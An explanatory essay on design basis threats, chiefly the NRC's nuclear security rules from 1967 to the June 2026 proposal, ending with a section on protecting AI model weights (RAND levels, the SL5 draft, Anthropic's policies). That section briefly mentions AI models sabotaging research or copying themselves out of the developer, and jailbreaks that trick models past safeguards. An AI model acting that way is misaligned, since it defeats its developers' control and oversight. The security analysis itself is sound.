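Since 1967, a federal regulation often called the enemy-of-the-state rule (10 CFR 50.13) has exempted American reactor operators from defending against enemies of the United States, whether foreign governments or other persons. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote it amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the earlier court accepted that designing reactors to withstand every modern weapon was not practicable and that the risk of enemy attack was "shared by the nation as a whole".

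The rule defines attackers by who they are, which a DBT is meant to avoid. Guards who see six armed people cutting the fence can't tell whether a foreign government sent them. An AI developer would have the same difficulty telling state hackers from criminals.

By 2007, some critics were asking why a group like al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the state, while the industry argued that any stronger attacker in the DBT would conflict with the exemption in section 50.13. The NRC replied that the DBT covers a range of capabilities, and that an attacker outside this range is beyond the DBT whether or not he is an "enemy". It could therefore strengthen the DBT without breaching section 50.13, for example if private guards gained better means of defence. The NRC had argued similarly in 1994, when it added truck bombs to the DBT and the industry claimed the exemption. It said then that a vehicle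 barrier was far more practical than a defence against missiles.

Several commenters wanted a clear boundary between the operator's duty and the government's. The NRC called a set boundary neither possible nor desirable, and said it was better for operators and government to combine their efforts against the widest range of attacks. Cooperation helps during an attack, but without a boundary set beforehand, each side can assume that the other has prepared for the attacks that neither is clearly responsible for.

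### The decision on aircraft

In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider attacks from the air, among other threats, when it revised its DBTs. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the draft rule favoured barriers such as "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables built at a distance from a plant's important buildings. The NRC considered air attacks but left them out of the revised DBTs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require power companies to stop an aircraft attack, mainly because stopping an aircraft in flight takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles. Even if a power company had them, it would need time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and to get permission to fire, and the weapons could harm people living nearby. The Commission also pointed to other agencies' measures, including reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and better passenger screening.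 Operators had plans for limiting the damage if an aircraft still hit a plant. Engineering studies of a limited number of plants had found it unlikely that a crash would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

The argument about missiles is convincing, but it does not apply to steel shields, which can be used without permission. The NRC rejected the shields because it considered existing measures sufficient, so its case against them depends on how much damage an aircraft crash would do.

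Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the rule together with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California. The State of New York joined the challenge. Public Citizen says the two groups had already sued the NRC for revising the DBT without a proper rulemaking, and that the case ended when the agency agreed to hold one.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge on 24 July 2009. The majority held that the NRC had not acted arbitrarily in excluding air attacks from the design basis threat, and that it could lawfully find protection adequate without requiring shields. The judges reasoned that an aircraft used as a weapon resembles a missile, because no crew survives the impact for the guards to fight. They accepted that the NRC could rely on other agencies without ignoring the risk. Congress had required the NRC to "consider" air attacks, but not to include them in the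 design basis threat.

The judges also found nothing in the record to support the claim that cost had shaped the decision. They said a limit on the size of a guard force could reflect practical problems, such as housing a private "standing army".

The court decided only whether the NRC's decision was lawful, which is a lower test than whether it was right. Judges reviewing an agency in this way may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and the majority quoted an earlier court's remark that the NRC's conclusion could stand "right or wrong".

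Judge Sidney Thomas dissented in part. He accepted the NRC's standard for dividing responsibility, and noted that nobody disputed that the threat from airliners was credible. But he thought the agency's reassurance about the damage contradicted every study in the administrative record, including some the NRC had commissioned. In one study, Argonne National Laboratory warned that a strike could cause "serious damage if not total meltdown". The majority noted that the worst case would require several failures at once. Thomas objected to the weaker part of the NRC's case, because a court can accept that missiles are the military's responsibility and still ask for better evidence that a building will survive.

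In February 2009 the NRC announced that applicants for new reactors would have to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the effects of a large airliner's impact, though it still treated such a crash as beyond the design basis. A regulator can therefore require operators to plan for an attacker they do not have to defeat, and that requirement is easier to meet before construction begins.

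### What the industry objected to in 2003

The 2007 rule grew out of a more detailed DBT that the NRC had imposed by order in April 2003. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the NRC's process for writing that earlier DBT generally logical and well defined. NRC analysts had screened reports of terrorist capabilities by asking, for example, who had used a weapon, how often, and whether in a stable country or a civil war.

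The analysts sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to several parts of it. The table shows what happened to the main elements.

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None listed by GAO | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
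| Vehicle bomb | Attack unlikely; police would probably detect it; some sites lack room for barriers | Reduced to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against; typical of an enemy of the United States | Several removed | Two more removed |
| Active, violent insider | No cost-effective defence found | Kept | Kept, but programmes to check staff reliability could reduce the likelihood |
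| Weight each attacker carries | None listed by GAO | Set by how fast attackers need to move | Reduced |

The staff gave reasons other than the industry's objections. They said that attackers had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that terrorists had seldom used the weapons the staff removed from it. But the staff also said it was not "reasonable or practical" to include the larger bomb, which is a judgment about the defence.

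The commissioners' decision to remove the two weapons is harder to explain by the intelligence. The staff had identified one in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The decision document included no reason for removing them. In written comments, one commissioner called them typical of an enemy of the United States, and another accepted that the threat had grown but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face it. A third wanted to keep both, and told GAO that he supported one of them because the defence against it was affordable.

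GAO concluded that the process had created the opportunity for industry influence, and the appearance of it, because the same analysts were assessing intelligence and hearing objections at the same time. It did not conclude that the industry had dictated the threat. NRC officials answered that further analysis had led to the changes, and that they had combined the two tasks to save time after the threat increased. They promised to separate them in future. In a follow-up, GAO reported that the NRC had assigned other branches to collect comments, and that its threat analysts would first give senior managers their own assessment.

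GAO also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for what a private force can reasonably defend against, including how they would weigh each factor. Officials objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and said the commissioners' voting records explained their decisions well enough. The agency kept this position in its 2007 rule, arguing that prescriptive criteria would unnecessarily limit its judgment. Flexibility is valuable when threats change, but without criteria it is hard to tell whether a decision reflects what guards can do or what their employers want to pay.

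### Is the threat cut to fit the budget?

In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than GAO. She called the report "shocking" and said it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". Her charge raises a serious objection to the whole method. If a regulator starts with the guards that companies can afford and then writes a DBT that those guards can defeat, sites will pass their tests without anyone learning whether they could stop a realistic attacker.

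The Department of Energy's DBT for sites where sabotage could release radiation gives the objection some support. The department told GAO that it had used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers, but its DBT included several weapons that the NRC's did not. NRC staff had considered some of these weapons but removed them while drafting. This does not prove that cost caused the difference, because agencies can interpret the same evidence differently.

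The regulator's staff did hold firm on some points. They kept the violent insider in the design basis threat despite industry estimates of $2 million to $8 million a site for equipment and another $5 million a year for personnel. By the industry's count, operators had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

Defenders of the threshold reply that private defence must have a limit, because someone can always imagine one more attacker than a site can defeat, and a company cannot keep an army. They argue that the state, which already has an army, police and intelligence services, should take responsibility for attacks beyond that limit.

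This reply is strongest where the law limits the guards. Private officers generally have access only to weapons that civilians may own, and the most powerful weapons remain with the military and the police. According to GAO, the commissioners accepted that plants need not "defeat" the DBT attackers, because doing so might require offensive tactics that private guards may not legally use. Plants do have to stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

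Lack of land is a real limit too, but only at some sites. One commissioner suggested keeping a larger vehicle bomb in the DBT and exempting plants without enough room for barriers. That way, the NRC would have known which plants remained exposed. Lowering the bomb size for every plant also excused those with enough room from protecting against the larger bomb.

Cost is the weakest reason for limiting what an operator must defend against. The industry estimated that defending against one disputed weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million a site at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. That is expensive but not impossible for companies that had already spent an average of $18 million a site. A regulator may still decide that the protection is not worth the price, but it should then say that it has accepted a risk, not that private guards could not do the job.

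The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied that it had set the level of the DBT based on cost, and said the law did not allow it to. It added that its secret guidance on implementing the DBT might consider the relative costs of different methods. That guidance also contains the number of attackers and the size of the bomb, and because it is secret, outsiders cannot check how well the agency keeps cost separate from the threat level.

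Some critics proposed that the federal government take over guarding nuclear plants. The NRC estimated that this would require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year. It also feared confusion in an emergency, because federal guards and company engineers would answer to different managers. Stationing police or the National Guard outside a plant when the threat rises avoids most of that problem, and several sites had already done it.

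### What the state has to provide

The state can defend against attackers beyond the DBT only if some public body has the people and equipment to stop them and knows that this is its job. The NRC can't guarantee this because it can't order troops to a plant, so when it excludes an attacker from the DBT, it relies on agencies it does not control.

The state's help must also arrive in time. Suppose twelve attackers would need 15 minutes after the first alarm to get past a plant's guards and destroy its cooling equipment, and the nearest suitable police unit would need 40 minutes to arrive. The state's planned response would come 25 minutes too late. The state could station the unit closer, or pay the operator to add barriers that delay the attackers for longer.

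The commissioners accepted in 2003 that an attack might come without specific warning. Planners should therefore measure the state's response time from the first alarm, as they do for the site's own guards.

Two commenters told the NRC that outside help could not reach plants in some large cities in time. The agency disagreed, but said that outside responders' capabilities were beyond the scope of the DBT rule. This answer was awkward because the NRC relied on those responders to justify what the rule left out. The agency did describe a programme of joint reviews, led by the Department of Homeland Security, of how operators, police and emergency services would respond. The department had completed 14 of these reviews by December 2005, according to GAO.

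Exercises could show whether the arrangements work, but when GAO examined the NRC's mock attacks, they did not directly test outside agencies. Plants only simulated the calls they would make to the police, so the exercises could not reveal a police unit that was short of staff or stuck in traffic.

In March 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held a tabletop exercise on aircraft attacks at its headquarters with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the military. The participants confirmed who was responsible for what and clarified how they would communicate. The exercise did not test whether they could find a hijacked airliner, decide that it was hostile and reach it before it reached the plant.

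## How a design basis threat is reviewed and revised

A DBT will go out of date because attackers buy better tools and copy each other's methods. The IAEA advises states to review their threat assessments and DBTs periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months. Reviewers should repeat the process that produced the original assessment.

### Review and revision

A review checks whether the documents still cover every credible attacker, and it may lead to no changes. If the assessment has missed a credible threat, the state should revise the assessment. The IAEA also calls for a new DBT when changes to the assessment are "substantial and fundamental".

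The higher bar for revising the DBT makes sense because a review takes only the analysts' time, while a new DBT may force operators to rebuild their defences. Suppose police discover a gang of four burglars with hand tools near the store with the steel door. The gang belongs in the threat assessment, but the store's DBT already includes five armed attackers with power tools, so the operator doesn't have to change anything. If the gang had also bribed a technician to switch off the alarms, the DBT would be too weak, because it assumes an insider who only supplies information.

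Some events should start a review early. The IAEA lists any act, at home or abroad, that significantly changes the threat, even if it had nothing to do with nuclear material, as well as changes in law or policy that shift responsibilities and changes at the facilities themselves. Regulators, technical organisations and operators can also propose a review. An operator might use this to ask for a weaker attacker in the design basis threat, so the authority should check that the request reflects a change in the threat and not just in the operator's budget.

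Changes at a facility can justify a stronger or weaker DBT. The IAEA's examples include a move to more highly enriched material, which could make the consequences of an attack worse, and a move to a lower category of material, which could make them less severe.

Frequent reviews still leave a delay. Suppose a gang acquires a new explosive the day after a review ends. The next review may start 18 months later, the authority may need six months to revise the DBT, and operators may need two years to build new barriers. The sites would then be exposed for four years, even if everyone kept to the schedule.

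### Acting before the text changes

For threats too urgent to wait for a revision, the IAEA suggests that states set up elevated threat levels in advance, each with its own list of extra measures. When the authorities raise the level, operators already know which measures to add. The table shows an invented scheme for the store.

| Level | What starts it | Extra measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing unusual | None |
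| Elevated | A credible report that a local group has a new tool or method | Guards wait beside the store, which cuts their response from six minutes to two |
| High | A credible report of a plan to attack a store of this kind | The same, with no deliveries and police at the gate |

Suppose the operator has fitted the inner grille behind the steel door, and police then learn that a gang has a tool that can cut through the door and the grille in 20 seconds each. The thieves would reach the door 90 seconds after the alarm, pass the grille 40 seconds later, spend two minutes collecting the material and be back at the fence after 5 minutes and 40 seconds, 20 seconds before the guards arrived. At the elevated level, the guards would arrive after two minutes, while the thieves were still cutting the grille.

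An operator may hear of a new danger before the government does, perhaps from a supplier or another plant. The IAEA wants operators to pass such reports to the regulator, so that the authorities can judge whether they are credible and how urgently to respond. It also wants the authorities to have a process for sharing threat information with operators. A country that keeps its DBT secret needs information to flow in both directions, because an operator can't ask for help against a threat it doesn't know about.

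American rules contain a measure of this kind. The text that the NRC (2026) proposed in June would require power plants to apply a two-person rule in their vital areas in response to a credible threat to the site.

Preset measures work only against dangers that somebody roughly foresaw. Moving guards closer to the door would do little against explosives dropped on the roof. The measures are also hard to sustain, because guards tire and overtime is expensive. If the new tool becomes common, the authority should put it into the DBT and let the operator build a stronger grille.

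### Building for a later attacker

An authority can reduce the effect of these delays by adding a margin to the attacker in the DBT. If a threat grows steadily, the margin should cover its growth until the next set of defences is ready:

Margin = growth per year × (review interval + time to revise + time to build)

Suppose thieves now use 4 kilograms of explosive, and analysts expect the amount to grow by 1 kilogram a year. With the delays in the earlier example, the margin is 1 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 2), or 4 kilograms, so the DBT should assume 8 kilograms. The formula's weakness is that threats often grow in jumps, and a margin of a few extra kilograms would not have prepared anybody for the first truck bomb.

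The problem is greater for a new facility, which may operate for decades, and the IAEA suggests that states might design such a facility to withstand a stronger attacker than today's. Nobody can estimate what explosives attackers will have in 40 years, but a designer can leave enough land for vehicle barriers or put vital equipment underground. In 2003, the American nuclear industry argued that some plants lacked room for barriers against a larger vehicle bomb. It could not have argued this if those plants had been built with a few extra acres.

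The NRC now proposes that applicants for new reactors consider safety and security together from the start, and solve security problems through design where possible. It says this can be significantly cheaper than changing a finished plant. But the NRC does not propose that designers assume an attacker stronger than the one in the current DBT. A company could use the savings to build a plant that only just defeats today's attackers, and its successors would have to make expensive changes to the finished plant when the threat grew.

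### The American record from 1979

The NRC put its DBTs into regulations in 1979 and has reviewed the threat since then. The number of attackers was secret. Critics of the agency have put the figure for the 1990s at three attackers and one passive insider. That estimate fits the public wording of the time, "several persons", but outsiders cannot check it.

In February 1993 terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, and in 1994 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a vehicle bomb to the DBT. The full process took much longer after the attacks of September 2001. The table gives the NRC's dates.

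| Date | Step | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2003 | The NRC strengthens the DBTs by order | 1 year 7 months |
| 23 July 2004 | The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizen group, petitions for a stronger DBT | 2 years 10 months |
| 8 August 2005 | The Energy Policy Act requires the NRC to revise the DBTs by rule | 3 years 10 months |
| 7 November 2005 | The NRC publishes a draft rule | 4 years 1 month |
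| 19 March 2007 | The NRC publishes the final rule | 5 years 6 months |
| 18 April 2007 | The rule takes effect | 5 years 7 months |

The plants got better protection before the last of these dates. The 2003 orders required operators to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the buildings, and screen staff more thoroughly. The NRC had also issued other security orders before then. The 2007 rule mostly made the general features of the 2003 orders permanent, after the agency had seen how they worked in practice.

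Orders let a regulator act quickly, but the public had no chance to comment on the stronger DBT before it took effect. The slower rulemaking gave people that chance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites public comments among its reasons for adding an explicit cyber threat to the final rule. A regulator can get both benefits by issuing an order first and a rule afterwards, provided the rule takes less than four years.

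Sites with Category II material waited far longer for new rules. This material is less useful for a bomb than Category I, but thieves might still want it. The NRC set its rules for protecting Category II material in 1979. Government studies, some of them prompted by the 2001 attacks, found weaknesses that the rules did not address. The agency then ordered extra measures for fuel facilities with Category I and Category III material, but not for Category II, because only non-power reactors held it at the time. Those reactors took extra precautions in 2002 and 2003, which the NRC recorded in letters. The NRC did not propose new rules for the whole category until 2026, when companies were planning reactors that would use such fuel. Those plans seem to have prompted the proposal more than the known weaknesses did.

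### The twelve factors

The Energy Policy Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider twelve factors when it revised the DBTs. Most of these concerned the attackers, but the list also included the theft of nuclear material, attacks on spent fuel shipments and the adequacy of emergency planning. The table lists the main factors with the NRC's response in the public rule.

| Factor in the Act | Response in the 2007 rule |
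|---|---|
| Several coordinated teams | Attackers may split into groups and use several entry points |
| Suicide attacks | Attackers are more willing to kill or be killed |
| Help from several employees; detailed knowledge of the plant | Provisions on inside help, with no stated number of insiders |
| Attack by water | A waterborne vehicle bomb, and boats as transport |
| Attack by air | Left out |
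| Cyberattack | A new entry, without details |
| Biochemical attack | No new entry, because the rule already covered incapacitating agents |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Wording that no longer sets an upper limit on weapons; bomb sizes stay secret |
| Long-lasting fires | No separate entry |

The rule also allowed a vehicle bomb to support an armed assault, where the old text had treated the bomb by itself.

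Some commenters complained that the agency had put off considering several of the factors until the final rule, which left the public unable to respond to its views. The NRC replied that it had listed all twelve in the draft and asked how it should address them. That may meet a legal duty to give notice, but people can give more useful criticism when they have a position to respond to. The NRC had stated its position on air attacks in the draft, which was to leave protection to airports and airlines.

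The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned for more than the Act required. It wanted a DBT that covered the abilities shown by the September 2001 attackers plus a margin of safety, and it wanted shields against aircraft. The NRC granted part of the petition. Requiring a margin above the worst known attack would have reduced the agency's discretion, but it would also have based the DBT on a past attack rather than on what future attackers might do.

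### How the guidance fell behind on computers

International guidance can also lag. The IAEA introduced the DBT into its recommendations in 1999, twenty years after the NRC had put one into regulations. Its first guide to writing one, in 2009, listed "cyber skills" among an attacker's attributes but included little else about them. The guide was therefore of little help to officials when the agency recommended in 2011 that states protect computers in line with their threat assessment or DBT.

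The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), the formal proposal for a new guide, acknowledged that just noting "cyber skills" was not enough. Its other reasons for a new version came largely from the guide's users. At a workshop in July 2014, member states said that the 2009 version did not explain well enough how to write a DBT for one facility or for transport. Its use of "threat assessment" for an alternative to a DBT also confused them, so the new version calls that alternative a "representative threat statement". Experts asked for more guidance on insiders with computer skills.

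Specialists whom the IAEA had consulted did not want to start again, because they thought the existing method worked in principle for all credible threats, including cyberattacks. The agency could add new attributes without replacing the method, which is an advantage of defining threats by attributes. In the 2021 version, the model DBT has six rows for cyber attributes, from software tools to influence over the supply chain.

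The IAEA planned to publish the new guide by the end of 2018 but published it in May 2021, more than two years late and twelve years after the first guide. Part of the delay came from the procedure, which gives member states 120 days to comment on a draft and requires committees to approve it at several stages. This process gives the guidance wide support but is too slow for details that change quickly. A state that waited for the IAEA to describe cyberattackers before defending against them would have started a decade late.

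### Drones

Drones show how a new capability can fail to fit the existing entries in a DBT. The public American DBT has no entry for attacks from the air, but the NRC had airliners in mind when it left out such attacks, and a small drone has little in common with an airliner. A few people could carry a drone to the fence, use it to watch the guards and then fly explosives over the barriers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's secret documents may already cover some of these uses, within the limits of the public wording. That wording probably covers a drone that helps attackers on the ground see, since the drone is equipment for an armed assault. It is much less clear that the wording covers a drone carrying a bomb, because the agency deliberately left air attacks out of the rule.

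The June 2026 proposal does not settle this, because its only direct change on drones concerns reporting. Operators already have to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about suspicious aircraft, and the NRC wants to replace "aircraft" with "crewed/uncrewed aviation-related assets". Operators would also report to the appropriate FAA office instead of the local control tower. Better reports could help analysts notice a pattern, but the change would not require plants to withstand a drone attack.

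The IAEA's model DBT is more flexible here because an authority can enter "air" as the attackers' pathway. The agency also advises reviewers to consider new capabilities with no known link to nuclear security, which would include drones that armed groups have used elsewhere. The authority would still have to decide whether to make operators responsible for defending against them. The NRC's argument about military weapons applies to shooting drones down, but not to nets or stronger roofs, which operators don't need permission to use in an emergency.

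### The June 2026 proposal

On 26 June 2026 the NRC proposed the most extensive changes to its security rules in years, but they would not change the DBT itself. The amendments do not include section 73.1, which contains the DBTs, and power plants that cannot rule out a serious release would still have to defend against the DBT for sabotage. The proposal would change what operators must do about the attacker the DBT describes and, in some cases, whether they must do anything about it.

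The agency was following Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, including changes to reactor security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and make the rules responsive to credible risks. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings, with nearly all of the money going to the industry. These figures include savings from changes to drug testing and working hours, so they do not show how much would come from security.

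Several of the changes would reduce practice and checks:

- Power plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four.
- Each member of a shift would take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year, although the plant would still run at least one a year.
- Operators would no longer repeat credit checks on staff who already have access.
- Updated guidance would drop about 19 percent of the recommended computer security controls.

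The NRC argues that guard forces now have mature training programmes and that letting operators decide what practice their staff need works better than a fixed rule. That is reasonable for an experienced force, but the agency itself asks whether the same relief should apply to new reactors, whose guards have no such record. It also argues that repeat credit checks add little, and that criminal records and observation by colleagues reveal problems more effectively. But debt can turn a trusted employee into an insider threat years after hiring, and Sharif Mobley's colleagues did not report him.

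#### A DBT that decides who needs guards

The most important change would have each operator use the DBT for a new purpose, which is to identify "achievable target sets". These are sets of equipment that the DBT attackers could destroy, causing a radiation release above the NRC's dose limits that nobody could prevent even after the attackers could no longer interfere.

If a plant had no such equipment, and did not depend on guards or emergency action to reach that result, the NRC would exempt it from the rest of its main physical security rule, including the requirements for alarms and armed responders. Rules on computer security and access would still apply. A plant that did depend on guards or emergency action would have to make sure they worked against the DBT attackers. All other plants would have to meet the full requirements. The NRC expects new designs, rather than existing reactors,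 to benefit most from the added flexibility.

There is a good argument for this exemption, since guards are a waste of money at a plant that attackers cannot turn into a danger to the public. But it would depend heavily on the attributes in the DBT. Suppose a small reactor has its cooling equipment behind a concrete wall that withstands 6 kilograms of explosive, and the DBT attackers carry 4. The plant would need no armed responders. If the NRC later raised the charge to 8 kilograms, attackers could reach the equipment, and the operator would have to create a guard force. An existing plant, which already has guards, might only have to add a few. The industry would therefore have a stronger reason to oppose any increase in the DBT.

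#### What counts as enough

The NRC also wants to replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in its security rules. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same in practice, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. If so, the change only makes the security rules consistent with the safety rules. But a reader comparing the old and new texts could easily conclude that the standard has fallen, and operators who want to spend less may argue that it has.

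Another proposed change would let plants rely partly or entirely on police or other outside forces for their armed response. Plants would need the commissioners' approval in advance to rely on them entirely. The change would shift some responsibility for defense from the operator to the state at some plants, while the definition of the attacker would stay the same. It would also make the speed of outside help far more important. The proposal is harder to defend because the NRC's exercises have not routinely tested the police.

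The NRC also uses the DBT to justify looser rules for Safeguards Information, the protected documents that include security plans and some details of the sabotage DBT. Staff must now keep these documents on standalone computers. The NRC wants to let people view them over a network with specified protections, partly because the DBT focuses on attackers who do not work for a state. This stretches the DBT beyond its purpose, which is to define whom private guards should have to fight. It was not meant to cover everyone who might want to steal a security plan. A foreign intelligence service could steal a plan and pass it to the kind of group that the guards do have to fight.

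#### Critics and the regulator's own capacity

When Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote about the changes to exercises in the spring, he objected that companies have little reason to look for weaknesses they must pay to fix. The same objection applies to the proposal, under which operators would decide how many responders they needed and how often to review their programmes. The NRC would check their decisions through plans and inspections, but it was also reducing the inspections.

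The NRC has also been losing the experienced staff that performance-based rules require, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, a news report on a separate rule. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. An inexperienced inspector can check that a site has ten armed responders, but may struggle to judge whether a company's argument for needing only six is sound.

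#### No final rule yet

The public had about a month to comment, until 27 July 2026. In 2005 the NRC allowed 75 days for comments on its much shorter DBT rule, then extended the period by 30 days.

The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by early November. On 22 October it finalised a rule that lets reactor applicants reuse data from military and Energy Department projects. FedScoop reports that the agency called this the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order, which implies that the security rule was still pending. A rule on licensing hearings followed on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC dropped some of its original proposals for the hearings rule after taking comments, so the final security rule may also differ from the June text.

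### What drives revision

The public record suggests that regulators strengthen the attacker in a DBT mainly after shocks such as terrorist attacks. The NRC had reviewed the threat regularly since 1979, but it added the vehicle bomb only after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and attackers working in several groups only after September 11. Scheduled reviews may matter more than this record shows, because it leaves out changes to the secret documents. Still, if regular reviews were enough on their own, the NRC should have been able to add at least one of these threats before an attack demonstrated it.

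Politics affects how quickly a shock leads to a permanent rule, and it can start a revision even when there has been no shock. Congress ordered the NRC to reconsider the attacker in 2005, and the president ordered it to reconsider the burden on operators in 2025, though the agency does not claim in its proposal that attackers have become weaker. Cost affects both kinds of revision. Objections about cost came up while the NRC was writing the 2003 DBT, and savings are an explicit aim of the 2026 proposal.

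A government that wants cheaper security can define a weaker attacker in the DBT or require less proof that a site can defeat the existing one. The second option attracts less attention because officials can truthfully say that the DBT has not changed. Anyone assessing whether a revision has weakened security therefore has to look at exercises, inspections and exemptions as well as the list of attributes.

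Regulators could also make their scheduled reviews easier to trust by publishing the date of each review and whether it led to a revision, while keeping the numbers secret. Attackers would learn very little from this, and the public would at least know whether regulators had reviewed the threat since the last attack.

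## What a design basis threat for AI model weights would contain

A DBT could also describe the people who might steal an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns using huge amounts of data and computing power. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on the weights because a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

Customers normally reach a model through the developer's servers, where filters can block a request and staff can close an account. A thief with the weights can run the model elsewhere and avoid both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also thinks a little further training would probably remove the safeguards built into the model.

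An intruder could instead alter the weights and leave them in place. The developer and its customers would then rely on a model that might perform worse or, as RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns, expose them to targeted attacks. Copying and tampering correspond roughly to theft and sabotage at a nuclear site. They need different defences, because a limit on outgoing data slows copying but doesn't reveal tampering.

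### RAND's grades and the SL5 attacker

A RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also sorts attackers into five operational capacity levels, from opportunistic criminals who want money (OC1) to state operations with vast resources (OC5), and estimates which attackers could carry out each kind of attack. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against attackers at the OC level with the same number.

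The grades combine examples of attackers with figures for people, time and money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that SL5 has to stop in the same way. It gives a category, the top-priority operations of the world's most cyber-capable institutions, and compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion, and who use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. An engineer can use these attributes to ask, for instance, whether a defence would still hold in the third year of an operation.

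The names given to attackers at lower security levels can mislead. The 2026 article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3, a standard for disrupting cybercrime syndicates and "insider threats". But an insider could be a receptionist or an engineer who works with the weights every day, and the same measures are unlikely to stop both.

A single scale also raises all the attributes together, so an attacker with a higher grade is stronger in every one. Real attackers can be strong in one attribute and weak in others. An engineer acting alone may have no money or helpers but better access than a hundred outsiders. A DBT can describe that engineer accurately because it lists each attribute separately.

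Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI developers and data centre companies. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Besides weights, the draft's protections cover research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and outputs that somebody could use to imitate the model.

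The draft standard starts with the strongest attackers, so it does not exclude any outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a distinct insider threat, but they leave measures specific to such models to later versions. The building requirements depend on whether a developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

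Research ideas probably need a separate description of the attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches five further security levels to the same five grades of attacker, but points out that somebody can pass on an insight in a brief conversation. The limit on outgoing data that slows the copying of weights would not prevent that.

### How developers describe their attackers

Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of attackers in version 2.2 of its safety policy, which took effect in May 2025. The policy's ASL-3 security standard, for models with more dangerous abilities, covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state actors with state-level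 resources who could develop new attacks from unpublished software flaws that have no fix yet.

Most of these names are categories, but which of the two lists an attacker belongs on depends on its attributes. A criminal gang was in scope if it used familiar methods, and out of scope if it had a state's resources and could develop new methods. Anthropic therefore needed attributes to decide where its duty ended, though it did not quantify them.

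The entry for employees in Anthropic's standard covered fewer people than it appeared to. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. The footnote's definition would suit a DBT because it depends on what a person can reach, not on job title or loyalty.

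Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reproduces a changelog that also records the company's reasons. For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI system itself. The point about few employees is weak, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone access to the model, and Anthropic could not fix that afterwards as it could a jailbreak. Outsiders can at least make this objection because Anthropic put its reasons in writing.

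Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, replaces fixed lists of controls for future models with a call for developers to make strong arguments about particular attackers. The table shows the attackers the policy associates with three abilities a model might have.

| What the model can do | Attackers to consider | Security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
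| Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Anyone, including people backed by top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly RAND SL4 |

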